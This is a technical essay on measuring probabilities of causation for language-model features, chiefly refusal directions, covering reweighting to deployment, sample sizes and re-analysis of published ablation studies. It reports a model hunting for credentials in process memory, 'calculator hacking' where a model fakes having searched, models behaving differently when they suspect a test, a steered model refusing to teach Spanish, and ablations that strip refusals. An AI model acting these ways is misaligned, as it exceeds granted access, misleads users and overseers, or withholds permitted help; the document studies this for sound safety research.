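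A set of features can have a high PNS simply because it is too large. Removing half the model would stop nearly all refusals because it would remove general abilities that refusing depends on. Some members of a set may also contribute nothing. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) split a refusal direction into sparse-autoencoder units and found that only one has the causal effect, which it produces by writing the token that begins the refusal. A PNS for the full set would not separate that unit from the others. Reports should therefore give the smallest set that reaches roughly the same PNS, along with the result for other sets of the same size.

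Larger sets don't always have larger effects. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the GPT-2 circuit, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads increase the logit difference while the circuit works but reduce it when the circuit is ablated.

### What patching one place at a time cannot detect

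Most experiments change one component and let the rest of the model respond. Kadu and colleagues worked out which interactions such experiments can miss. Suppose head A feeds into head B, and each head's output is described by one number that is 0 in the ordinary run. If a researcher changes A's output to 1, B recomputes and its output also becomes 1.

The outputs could determine a logit difference by either of two rules. The plain rule sets it to B, and the interaction rule sets it to B + A × (B − A).

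| Experiment | A | B | Plain rule | Interaction rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch B alone | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Patch A alone | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch A, hold B at its ordinary value | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The rules agree whenever the researcher patches one head, with any value, and lets the other respond. The researcher can tell the rules apart only by setting both heads.

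Real connections between heads are less tidy than this. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs of GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, and considered every interaction that a cubic polynomial can express. Every such interaction would have some effect even when they patched one site at a time. But in 171 runs, the interaction that the connection predicts would be more than ten times as large, in mean square, when they patched both sites. These figures describe how visible an interaction would be if it existed, not whether the models contain one.

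To test for an interaction directly, Kadu and colleagues compare four readings. Write Y(A, B) for the logit difference with the two heads set to given outputs, u and v for the replacement outputs of A and B, and 0 for an ordinary output. The four-point contrast is

Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

It is zero if B's effect stays the same after A has changed. With the numbers in the table, it is 2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 0 under the plain rule and 3 + 1 − 2 + 0 = 2 under the interaction rule.

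They ran this test on twelve pairs of heads in the GPT-2 circuit. In each pair, A was a head that steers name movers away from the repeated name, and B was a name mover. The median contrast was 2.62% of the name mover's typical effect, as mentioned earlier. That figure averages over 256 combinations of outputs, and the largest contrast in a typical run was 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small contrast in all eight sentence templates.

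The replication also compared these pairs with control heads that have no known role in the task, but the comparison was inconclusive because most of the controls' contrasts were too close to rounding error. Kadu and colleagues therefore treat the whole result as exploratory and limit it to these heads and outputs in GPT-2 small. Because they forced the name mover's output in every test, the experiment also leaves out A's main known effect, which is to change what the name mover writes.

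The same four runs can classify pairs of features for a yes-or-no behaviour, with each feature set to present or absent instead of u, v or 0. If a refusal scores 1 and an answer scores 0, the contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either feature is enough, 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when the model needs both, and 0 when only one of them matters. Researchers should count the prompts with each value, because in an average, redundancy on some prompts would cancel joint necessity on others. A near-zero contrast in the logit difference does not rule out redundancy or joint necessity, as the flagrant and borderline requests show.

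### Features whose effect reverses

The direction of an effect can depend on what else is active. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a study in which alcohol raised the risk of a stomach infection in younger people but lowered it in older ones. In the GPT-2 circuit, one backup head lowers the logit difference by 0.36 when the name mover heads are intact and raises it by 0.24 when they are removed.

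Amplifying a feature can also reverse its expected effect. Anthropic investigated a case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had to push a signed code change but lacked the credentials, so it searched for them and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. A sparse-autoencoder unit that Anthropic labels "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. When this unit was amplified, the model often flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue.

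Steering in the opposite direction also reduced the search, but the model pursued the task by ordinary means instead of refusing. A researcher who tested only one direction would conclude either that the unit promotes credential hunting (from suppressing it) or that it prevents it (from amplifying it). In some other settings, Anthropic found that moderate amplification made the unsafe action more common, until refusals replaced it at higher strengths. The reversal came well before the steering was strong enough to make the output incoherent.

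Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. On this account, a little amplification makes the action more likely, while more triggers a refusal that overrides it. The refusals are good evidence that the features represent the action as bad. Emotion directions provide weaker evidence. The ten emotion directions most similar to the unit are all negative and agitated, such as "disgusted" and "enraged", but even the closest have a cosine similarity of just 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction. A more direct test would be to amplify the unit while holding the refusal features at their ordinary values. If Anthropic is right, the rate of the unsafe action should then keep rising.

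Reversal is a serious problem for the formulas that give a single value for PNS, because they assume monotonicity. In an invented example, a model takes an unsafe action on 10% of prompts when a feature is absent, 60% when it is at medium strength and 15% when it is at high strength.

| Comparison | PNS assuming monotonicity | Possible PNS | Possible share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium strength against absent | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0 to 0.10 |
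| High strength against absent | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0 to 0.10 |
| High strength against medium | −0.45 | 0 to 0.15 | 0.45 to 0.60 |

A probability can't be negative, so a researcher who got −0.45 would at least notice that monotonicity fails. The 0.05 is more dangerous because it looks reasonable. A developer who tested only the high strength would report that the feature hardly matters and miss a strength at which the unsafe action is six times as common as without the feature.

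A dose curve, which plots the rate of the behaviour at several steering strengths, would show the peak. It needs to include negative strengths too, or it would miss cases like the credential search, where steering in either direction reduces the behaviour.

The curve can still hide opposite effects at a single strength, because the feature's effect may reverse at different strengths for different prompts. Each point on the curve should therefore include the share of cases in which the feature causes the behaviour and the share in which it prevents it. Anthropic resampled continuations of a transcript and published rates, which are only enough to put bounds on these two shares.

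The curve should also mark the feature's natural range, because the model may reach a peak inside that range in ordinary use, whereas a peak outside it matters only to people who steer the model. Anthropic's chart gives strength as a fraction of the average size of the residual stream, which isn't enough to tell whether the reversal falls inside the natural range.

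## The choice of prompts and the number needed

A feature's probabilities of necessity (PN), of sufficiency (PS), and of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) hold only for the prompt distribution on which a researcher measured them. A developer who wants these probabilities for the prompts that the public sends must therefore adjust the estimates from a safety test.

### Reweighting

Suppose a developer measures PNS separately for three kinds of request and finds 0.80 for direct harmful requests, 0.30 for disguised ones and 0.02 for ordinary ones. The PNS of any mixture is the average of these values, weighted by each group's share of the prompts. If the test set is 50% direct, 40% disguised and 10% ordinary, PNS is

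0.50 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.02 ≈ 0.52

If deployment traffic is 1% direct, 1% disguised and 98% ordinary, PNS is

0.01 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.03

PN and PS take more work, because PN weights each group by its number of prompts with both the feature and a refusal, and PS by its number with neither. Standard measures in medicine differ in a similar way. *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures* (2025) shows that a difference between two rates carries over to a new population by averaging it over that population's groups, while a ratio of rates also requires the new population's baseline rates.

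These invented figures are consistent with the three PNS values:

| Kind of request | Share with feature and refusal | PN | Share with neither | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Disguised | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For the deployment PN, the group weights are 0.01 × 0.90, 0.01 × 0.40 and 0.98 × 0.002, each divided by their sum. The weighted average of the three groups' PN values is 0.74.

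| Prompts | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Deployment | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

PNS falls by a factor of 17, but PN barely changes, because harmful requests still account for 87% of the refusals in which the feature is present. At least in this example, the test's PN is therefore a reliable guide to whether the feature explains the deployed model's refusals. The test's PNS, however, would greatly overstate how much of the traffic the feature affects.

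All of this assumes that the values within each group stay the same. The disguised requests in deployment must resemble those in the test, and they may stop doing so as soon as attackers invent a new disguise. A new system prompt or a search tool could change the values for every group at once. Reweighting also can't supply a value for a kind of request the test left out. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) complain in *External Validity* that researchers usually treat the target setting as similar enough and rarely state the formal conditions that would justify carrying a result over.

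Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how far rates of misbehaviour shift in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

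Most of that error came from differences between the test pipeline and the live product. When Williams and colleagues held the test environment fixed and changed only which deployment the conversations came from, the largest error was about 2.5-fold. They measured rates of behaviour, not PNS, but PNS depends on the same replies, so a researcher who reweights carefully could still misestimate PNS by running the prompts without the product's tools.

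They also found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within a single deployment than between one deployment and the next, though updates to system prompts may explain part of this. Deployment weights should therefore include a date. Researchers without access to private logs can use public conversations, but forecasts from these are less accurate. Those from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent production data.

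### Evaluation awareness in audits and in use

A model's awareness of being tested is a feature that differs sharply in frequency between tests and ordinary use. Anthropic looked for it in automated audits of Claude Mythos Preview by removing scenarios that mentioned testing and translating the model's activations into text. It found awareness in 7.6% of turns, mostly unspoken, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. In about 2,700 turns of internal coding use, it found unspoken awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%, and no spoken awareness.

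Let the feature be awareness and the behaviour be acting safely. PNS is again a weighted sum of PN and PS. The weight on PN is the share of turns in which the model is aware and acts safely, so it can't exceed 0.076 in the audits or about 0.003 in coding use. The weight on PS is the share of turns in which the model is unaware and acts unsafely, which depends mainly on the overall rate of unsafe turns. Suppose 2% of turns are unsafe whether or not the model is aware, PN is 0.10 and PS is 0.20 in both settings, and the ambiguous turns count as unaware.

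| Setting | Weight on PN | Weight on PS | PNS | Part of PNS from PN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 0.074 | 0.018 | 0.011 | 67% |
| Coding use | 0.0025 | 0.020 | 0.004 | 6% |

In the audits, PNS mostly reflects turns that were safe because the model suspected a test. In coding use, it mostly reflects unsafe turns that would have been safe if the model had suspected one. A small weight can still matter a great deal. The first group is only 0.7% of audit turns, but the audits recorded unsafe behaviour on only 2%.

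The weights also depend on the unit of counting. When Anthropic counted conversations instead of turns, 28.7% showed some unspoken awareness. If one suspicious moment can affect everything the model does afterwards, the conversation is the better unit, and the weight on PN could be almost four times as large as it is when counting turns.

The two settings also involve different tasks. The audits included threats of shutdown and agents with wide freedom in high-stakes situations, and Anthropic warns that real use with similar stakes might trigger more awareness than routine coding. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which draws on the UK AI Security Institute's coding use, distinguishes awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the test environment. If a task itself looks like a test, it will look like one in deployment too, so an evaluation with the same mix of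 tasks can still represent deployment. Comparing awareness rates on matched tasks would be more informative than comparing 7.6% with 0.3%.

In OpenAI's data, the contrast between tests and production traffic depends strongly on how awareness is defined. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in an alignment evaluation in 1.20% to 26.80% of alignment-test samples and 0.018% of production traffic, a ratio of 67 to 1,489. When they instead asked a separate copy of the model to classify each transcript, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, but also 5.38% of production traffic, a ratio of only 18 or 19. When they replayed real conversations, all three of their awareness measures came within a factor of 2.6 of production.

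Anthropic's later system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use. If a feature separated the two perfectly, it would be present in every test and absent in every deployment. Tests would then provide only PN and deployment only PS, and no reweighting could turn one into the other.

### When a probability of sufficiency carries over

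Sometimes a researcher knows how often a model refuses in deployment but can't steer it in that setting. *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (Cinelli and Pearl, 2020) shows when a steering result from another setting can be used to estimate the effect of steering in deployment. It illustrates this with a deliberately absurd trial of Russian roulette.

In Los Angeles, 17.5% of the people assigned to play die during the trial, compared with 1% of those who aren't. New York has no trial, but 5% of people there die without playing. The revolver works the same way in both cities and is indifferent to the player's health. Among people in Los Angeles who would otherwise have lived, the game kills

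(0.175 − 0.01) / 0.99 = 1/6

as it should with one bullet in six chambers. The same fraction applies in New York, so the death rate if everyone played would be 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/6, or 20.8%.

The quantity that carries over is the share of cases in which the cause would produce the outcome, among all cases where the outcome would not occur without the cause. In a randomised trial, this share equals PS. For a feature, the two can differ a lot, because PS leaves out prompts where the feature is naturally present. In the worked version of the earlier refusal example, where PNS is 0.40 and the model would answer 80% of prompts if the feature were absent, the share is 0.50 but PS is 0.24.

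Cinelli and Pearl's result applies when the outcome has independent causes, any one of which is enough to produce it, and only the causes other than the one being studied differ between populations. For refusal, the feature would have to cause refusal equally often on every kind of request that the model would otherwise answer. This seems unlikely if features add to a refusal score. In a set of more alarming requests, those that the model still answers tend to be closer to refusal, so the same increase in the score turns more of them into refusals.

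Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat refusal, cause a less obvious failure. Cinelli and Pearl warn that the result does not hold if something can settle the outcome regardless of the cause under study. In their analysis of vitamin A and child mortality, an example would be a fatal condition that the vitamin can't affect. Suppose that 20% of prompts contain a jailbreak that always prevents refusal, and that the feature triggers refusal on 40% of the rest, independently of other triggers. If the other triggers are active on 10% of prompts, the feature produces refusal on 31% of the prompts that the model would otherwise answer. If they are active on 50%, the figure falls to 27%, even though the frequency of jailbreaks and the effect of the feature are unchanged.

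Data can at least refute the assumption that two populations have the same values for two unknown shares. The first is the share of cases where the cause produces the outcome, among those that would otherwise lack it. The second is the share where the cause prevents the outcome, among those that would otherwise have it. Under this assumption, trials in the two populations give two equations, which can be solved for both shares. If Chicago also runs the roulette trial and finds 25% deaths with the game and 10% without, the shares are 1/6 and 0. The game then never saves anyone, and nobody has to assume monotonicity. If Chicago's rate without the game were 5%, the second share would be −1.03, which is impossible, so the two cities couldn't have the same values.

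With only one trial and no monotonicity, the result is a range. For New York, the range is 16.8% to 20.8%, and it narrows as the two cities' baseline rates get closer.

Cinelli and Pearl applied the method to vitamin A trials in two Indonesian provinces to predict survival among treated children in a district of Nepal. The predicted and observed rates were both 98.9%, but survival without treatment was about 98.5%, so a poor method could also have come close. A researcher with paired runs on two prompt sets can check the assumption more directly by comparing the share in each set.

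### What a count of pairs can establish

If the researcher drew the 100 prompts at random from a larger set, the counts for feature A in the section on paired runs provide estimates for that set. The table gives exact 95% binomial intervals.

| Quantity for feature A | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNS | 40 of 100 | 0.40 | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| Share prevented | 10 of 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.18 |
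| PN | 35 of 50 | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.82 |
| PS | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.49 |

PS has the widest interval because only 20 prompts lacked both the feature and a refusal. Researchers who choose harmful prompts for a refusal experiment will often have too few prompts of this kind. Larger experiments give narrower intervals. Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 units on 800 statements and found a PNS of 0.108, with an interval of about 0.09 to 0.13 if the statements are treated as a random sample.

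These intervals assume that cases are independent, but turns within the same conversation are not. If they were, Anthropic's seven aware turns in 2,700 would imply a rate between 0.1% and 0.5%. The 2,700 turns came from only 465 transcripts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

Feature B didn't prevent refusal on any of its 100 prompts, but that doesn't establish monotonicity. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no such case about 5% of the time, so this result rules out only rates above roughly 3%. A 3% rate would mean 30,000 cases in a million conversations. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts with no cases.

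This method can't reliably detect rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as in the reweighting above. To keep ratios finite when a category has no cases, they add half a case to the count and one to the sample size, which turns 0 in 100 into about 0.5%. That figure shouldn't be read as an upper limit.

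Reweighting can also magnify error. In a test of 400 prompts with the earlier weights, only 40 would be ordinary requests, but that group supplies almost two-thirds of the deployment PNS. If the feature causes refusal on one of the 40, the interval for that group runs from 0.1% to 13%, so the deployment PNS could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.14, even if the other two groups' values were known perfectly. A developer who plans to quote a deployment figure should test far more ordinary requests.

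### Sample sizes for the bounds

Estimating the Tian–Pearl bounds takes more data than counting pairs does. Li, Mao and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Adequate Size of Experimental and Observational Samples*, calculate how many samples keep the error in each bound on PNS within 0.05 at 95% confidence. A bound that consists of a single rate needs 385 samples, and one that subtracts two experimental rates needs 1,537. The longest formula combines two experimental and two observational rates, whose errors add up in the worst case, so it needs 6,147 experimental samples and 6,147 observational ones.

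Li, Mao and Pearl ran simulations with two artificial populations. When they used 385 or 1,537 samples of each kind, some estimated lower bounds exceeded the true PNS. With 6,147, the estimated ranges always contained the true value. However, the average error was below 0.05 with about 300 or more samples, and they recommend 1,537 of each kind for practical use.

Under greedy decoding, a researcher who runs each prompt in both states can estimate PNS to within 0.05 with only 385 prompts, or 770 runs, because PNS is then a single proportion. The worst case above takes 12,294 samples and gives only the ends of a range for PNS, which may be wide. Publishing the paired counts therefore helps readers more than any improvement in the bounds could.

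When only rates are available, calculating the bounds separately for each group of prompts can narrow them, as calculating them for each prompt did for sampled outputs. The lower bound rises if the feature raises refusal in one group, such as English prompts, and lowers it in another, such as French prompts, but stays the same if the feature raises refusal in every group.

*Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* proves that averaging over groups never widens the true bounds if the groups depend only on facts settled before the intervention, such as the language or topic of a prompt but not the length of the reply. Grouping narrows the bounds when the formula that sets a bound for the whole population differs from the one that sets it in at least one group. The paper cites a breast-cancer study of 192 patients, in which grouping lowered the upper bound on PNS from 0.237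 to 0.168 and left the lower bound at zero.

Each group needs enough data, so more groups are not always better in practice. In one simulation the paper describes, 15 yes-or-no facts about each person produced 32,768 possible groups. Even with five million experimental and five million observational samples, only 529 groups appeared more than 1,300 times in both sets.

Small groups also make the bounds look too narrow. A lower bound is the largest of several estimates, and the largest tends to be too high by chance. Upper bounds tend to be too low for the same reason. The paper avoids this by using one half of the data to choose the groups and formulas and the other half to calculate the bounds, then swapping the halves. Its intervals were wider than the usual method's, but they covered each end of the true range in at least 93.0% of simulated studies, while the usual method's coverage fell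 as low as 78.5%.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. But researchers often look at the results after, say, 100 prompts and then decide whether to continue. If they stop as soon as the interval looks favourable, it will miss the true value more than 5% of the time.

Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity defines its target, or estimand, as the average of a score between 0 and 1 over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. PNS fits this form if each prompt scores 1 when the feature causes refusal and 0 otherwise. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every prompt, with at least a 95% chance that *all* the intervals contain the true average. The researcher can therefore stop adding prompts at any time, for any reason.

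Asiaee offers two versions. The simpler one, based on Hoeffding's inequality, depends only on the number of runs. After 100 prompts, it gives a margin of 0.26, compared with about 0.10 for feature A's ordinary interval. The other version works like a series of bets against each possible value of the average. The bettor starts with one unit of money and bets on each new score. If the value is correct, the bettor has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method rules out any value against which the bettor reaches 20.

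Betting helps most when the scores vary little. On GPT-2 small's name-completion task, Asiaee copied the outputs of selected attention heads from a normal run into a run on a corrupted prompt, and scored each run by how much of the normal logit difference this restored. With 13 heads, the average score was 0.972. Showing that the average was at least 0.90 took 102 runs with betting and 1,875 with the simpler version. Showing that it was at least 0.95 took 357 runs with betting, while 2,000 runs weren't enough with the simpler version. With only three of the heads, showing the same two thresholds took 110 and 840 runs with betting, so the other ten add little by this measure.

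The number of prompts needed would fall much less for a PNS around 0.40, because a yes-or-no score with that average has nearly the maximum possible variance. It would fall more for a PNS close to 0 or 1. The GPT-2 score also replaces every negative value with 0, so a patch that made the model worse counts the same as one that did nothing. A high average on this score therefore gives less information about opposite effects than a PNS published with the share prevented.

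The method also lets a researcher concentrate on suspected failures and then reweight the results to keep the original target. In Asiaee's tests on a small image classifier, this took more runs than plain random sampling. Random sampling needed a median of 88 runs to show that a poor explanation was poor, while sampling that adapted to earlier failures needed 118. Confirming that a good explanation was good took a median of 1,217 runs with random sampling and 3,800 with adaptive sampling.

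Searching many features for the best one creates another error, because some will look good by luck. Asiaee's simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error among all the candidates. With 1,000 features, a result of zero in 100 prompts then rules out only rates above 9.4%, instead of those above 3%. Testing the chosen feature on fresh prompts makes this correction unnecessary. Asiaee acknowledges that no interval can correct for a poor choice of score or prompts.

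### What to report with a PNS

- The prompt distribution, including its source, date, groups and weights, and whether the prompts are a random sample or the whole set that the claim covers.
- The feature's two values, the rule for setting them, and the definition and judge of the behaviour.
- The four response-type counts for each group of prompts, split by whether the feature was naturally present. Readers can calculate PN, PS, PNS and the share prevented from these.
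- The decoding method and, for sampled outputs, either the prompt-by-prompt bounds or the coupling.
- The same counts for a control edit of similar size.
- An interval for each probability, the rule for stopping, and the number of features tried before this one.
- For any figure about deployment, the deployment weights and the reasons to expect each group's values to stay the same.

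## Published refusal experiments read as probabilities

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues traced refusal to a single direction that could switch it off or on. In 2025, Tom Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions with this effect, along with "concept cones", which are continuous ranges of such directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Many of these directions differ clearly, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but steering along any of them raises refusal to a similar degree.

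None of these papers reports a probability of necessity (PN), of sufficiency (PS), or of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). Some recent ones include enough data to calculate all three, but the values depend heavily on which refusals the researchers tested and what they counted as a refusal.

### Two groups of features in Gemma

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, gave Gemma-2-9B-IT 20 harmful requests and 20 questions about itself, such as what its system prompt says. The model refused all 40. They chose 250 sparse-autoencoder units that respond more to harmful requests than to ordinary questions (the harm group) and 250 that respond more to questions about the model (the self-reference group). They set each group to zero at one layer and counted the remaining refusals.

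The model refused every prompt with the features intact, so neither group can have been preventing a refusal, and the upper and lower bounds on PNS are equal. Ablating the harm group lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 1 to 0.55, so its PNS is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

| Group ablated | Prompts | Refusals before | Refusals after | PNS | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harmful | 20 | 11 | 0.45 | 0.23 to 0.68 |
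| Harm | Self-reference | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 to 0.17 |
| Self-reference | Self-reference | 20 | 7 | 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.85 |
| Self-reference | Harmful | 20 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.25 |

If we count a group as present whenever its features have their natural values, PN equals PNS here, because every prompt had the features and led to a refusal.

The intervals are wide, and they were calculated as if the hand-written prompts were a random sample. Still, the difference between the groups is hard to attribute to chance. On the harmful requests, ablating the harm group ended nine refusals and ablating the self-reference group ended one. If the groups were equally important for these prompts, a split at least this uneven would occur at most about 2% of the time. Ablating random units did not change the refusal rates, so the act of ablating units doesn't explain the result either.

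To test sufficiency, Khindkar and Povarova set each group to its average value on the prompts it responds to while asking the model 50 ordinary questions. The model refused eight with the harm group and seven with the self-reference group. In one case it declined to teach Spanish, saying that learning a language is "potentially dangerous". Random units produced no refusals in 150 runs. Assuming that the unedited model answered all 50 questions, as it did the ordinary questions in the ablation test, PS is 0.16 for the harm group (interval 0.07 to 0.29) and 0.14 for the self-reference group (0.06 to 0.27).

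"Necessary and sufficient for refusal" therefore describes neither group well. Each group is necessary for roughly half of the refusals of one kind and few or none of the other, and it is seldom sufficient to cause refusal of an ordinary question. These figures are also specific to groups of 250 units at layer 20. Larger groups stopped more refusals, and Khindkar and Povarova's tests at other layers gave different results.

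### Many sufficient directions, few necessary ones

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* provides larger samples. For three models, its appendix reports the share of refused prompts that each model stopped refusing after ablation, which is PN. The table shows results for one direction per model, computed from a fixed set of harmful and benign prompts. "Ill-posed" requests are ones the model refuses because they are incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities.

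| Model | Refusals tested | PN, content-policy refusals | PN, ill-posed requests | PN, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 227 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 232 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-1.8B-Chat | 256 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

For Gemma, the percentages imply 163 content-policy refusals and 64 refusals of ill-posed requests. These counts give PN intervals of 0.91 to 0.98 for content-policy refusals and 0.15 to 0.37 for refusals of ill-posed requests, so sampling error can't explain the gap. Gemma's overall PN of 0.76 depends on this mixture and would be 0.60 if the two kinds were equally common. On this evidence, one direction is nearly necessary for Gemma's safety refusals, as the 2024 paper would suggest, but Gemma still makes most of its other refusals without it.

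The appendix has a similar table for a Llama model, but those figures are not PN. The researchers chose the prompts because a Qwen model had refused them, and Llama may have answered some of them before any ablation.

The directions computed from a single kind of refusal behave very differently. On Gemma, the highest PN among the eleven is 0.14, for a direction based on requests for help with crimes. The other ten have a PN of 0.03 or less. Yet when the researchers steered Gemma along each direction, six of the directions made it refuse all 200 test prompts, so those six have a PS of 1 at that steering strength.

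A PS of 1 with a PN near 0 may mean that other features can cause refusal without that direction. It could also mean that the steering was strong enough to force a refusal by a route the model rarely uses. The steering strength of 100 is not obviously extreme, because Khindkar and Povarova found that harmful and ordinary prompts naturally differ by about 146 along a similar direction at the same layer of the same model. But the two numbers are hard to compare because the steering continued while the model wrote its reply. Either way, all six directions have a PS of 1, so we can't use PS to tell which of them the model uses.

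PS would be harder to trust at lower steering strengths. The researchers built the test set so that the unsteered model should refuse exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the benign ones. But with the steering strength set to zero, Llama refused 44% of the harmful prompts and 26% of the benign ones. Their record of which prompts the model refuses by default evidently didn't match its behavior in this experiment. This mismatch doesn't affect the PS of 1 for Gemma, because if the model refuses everything under steering, it doesn't matter which prompts it answered before.

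PN also varies widely with how researchers compute the direction. Two of the directions for Gemma each used 32 harmful and 32 benign prompts from WildGuardMix, but one has a PN of 0.02 and the other 0.76. A claim about "the refusal direction" needs to identify the exact direction, since a reader who recomputed it from similar prompts might get a very different result.

The paper argues for a shared core of refusal partly because a direction mixed from all eleven categories appears to work broadly. Its main table gives this direction a PN of 0.81 on Gemma. In the appendix, however, 0.81 is the PN of the best of five directions built a different way, and the mixed directions averaged only 0.43 to 0.46. The case for a shared core is therefore weaker than the main table suggests, at least for Gemma.

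### What counts as a refusal

Khindkar and Povarova detected refusals by searching for set phrases. They also had an OpenAI model classify the same kinds of output as formal refusals ("I cannot..."), deflections (which change the subject or the framing without refusing outright), or neither. Each definition of refusal gives a different PNS for the same ablation.

| What counts as a refusal | Harm group, harmful requests | Self-reference group, self-reference questions |
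|---|---|---|
| Set phrases | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Formal refusal, judged by the OpenAI model | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.60 |
| Formal refusal or deflection, judged by the OpenAI model | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The middle row has a range because the totals don't show whether ablation turned any deflections into refusals. The OpenAI model classified only 13 of the 20 original answers to self-reference questions as formal refusals, and eight of the answers given after ablation.

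The ranking of the two groups reverses between the top and bottom rows. When only set phrases count as refusals, the self-reference group looks more important for its prompts than the harm group does for harmful requests. When deflections also count, it looks less important, because after ablation the model mostly dropped the set phrases but still withheld the information. A separate compliance score, from 0 to 5, is consistent with the bottom row. Ablating the harm group raised the score by 0.85 on harmful requests, while ablating the self-reference group raised it by 0.20 on self-reference questions, with an interval that includes zero. For a developer worried about leaked system prompts, 0.10 is the more relevant figure.

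Another of their experiments measured only the model's wording. They added the direction that separates harmful from ordinary prompts while the model answered ten questions about itself. Matches with a list of safety terms, such as "harmful" and "illegal", rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, whereas random directions of the same size gave 1.13 to 2.16. The experiment doesn't test sufficiency for refusal, because the model already refuses such questions without the added direction.

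The experiment gives some evidence about sufficiency for a *style* of refusal. Suppose we count an answer as safety-worded if it has at least five matches per 100 tokens, a threshold I picked for illustration. One of the ten answers met this threshold before the direction was added and nine met it afterwards, so PNS for safety wording is between 0.8 and 0.9. PNS for refusing is 0 if the model refused all ten questions beforehand. Some of the increase in safety wording comes from stock phrases, because the list includes "I cannot provide".

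The eleven directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also produce different styles of refusal. When steered along the direction for requests that treat it as human, Gemma cited its own limitations in every refusal the researchers classified. When steered along the direction for help with crimes, it cited safety or ethics in 88% of the classified refusals.

That paper detected refusals with a trained classifier, WildGuard, and checked it against labels from three of the paper's authors on 450 responses. Where the three agreed, WildGuard matched them 96.3% of the time and phrase matching 90.0%. On all 450 responses, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. Most of the extra disagreement was on replies that asked for clarification or gave partial help. But an error rate of a few percent is as large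 as most of the single-category PNs, so comparing a direction at 0.004 with one at 0.03 tells us little.

Many experiments examine only the first token of a response, assuming that a reply that opens like a refusal will be one. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, compared the first token with the full response in models that accept spoken requests. Their first-token margin compares the scores of words that usually open a refusal with those of words that usually open a compliant answer. They ablated a harmful-versus-benign direction at a single layer and separately checked how many refusals became harmful answers.

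| Model | Refusal rate before | Margin before | Change in margin | Refusals that became harmful answers | Share of all harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.00 | 6.85 | −7.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Voxtral | 0.60 | 4.08 | −5.56 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Ultravox | 0.83 | 13.12 | −7.69 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| DeSTA | 0.87 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The margin moved by broadly similar amounts in all four models, but the share of refusals that became harmful answers ranged from three-quarters to zero. That share is a lower bound on PN for refusal, because a refusal can also become a harmless reply, which the share does not count. Multiplying the share by the original refusal rate gives a lower bound on PNS, shown in the last column.

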